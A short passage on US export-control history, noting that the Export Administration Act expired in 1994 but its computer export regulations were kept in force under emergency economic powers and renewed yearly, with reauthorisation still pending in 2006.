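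An expiry date may not force a decision. The Export Administration Act, the law behind the American computer controls, expired in August 1994, but the president used emergency economic powers to keep the regulations in force and renewed that step every year. In January 2006, McLoughlin and Fergusson still listed the Act's reauthorisation among the issues for Congress to consider.
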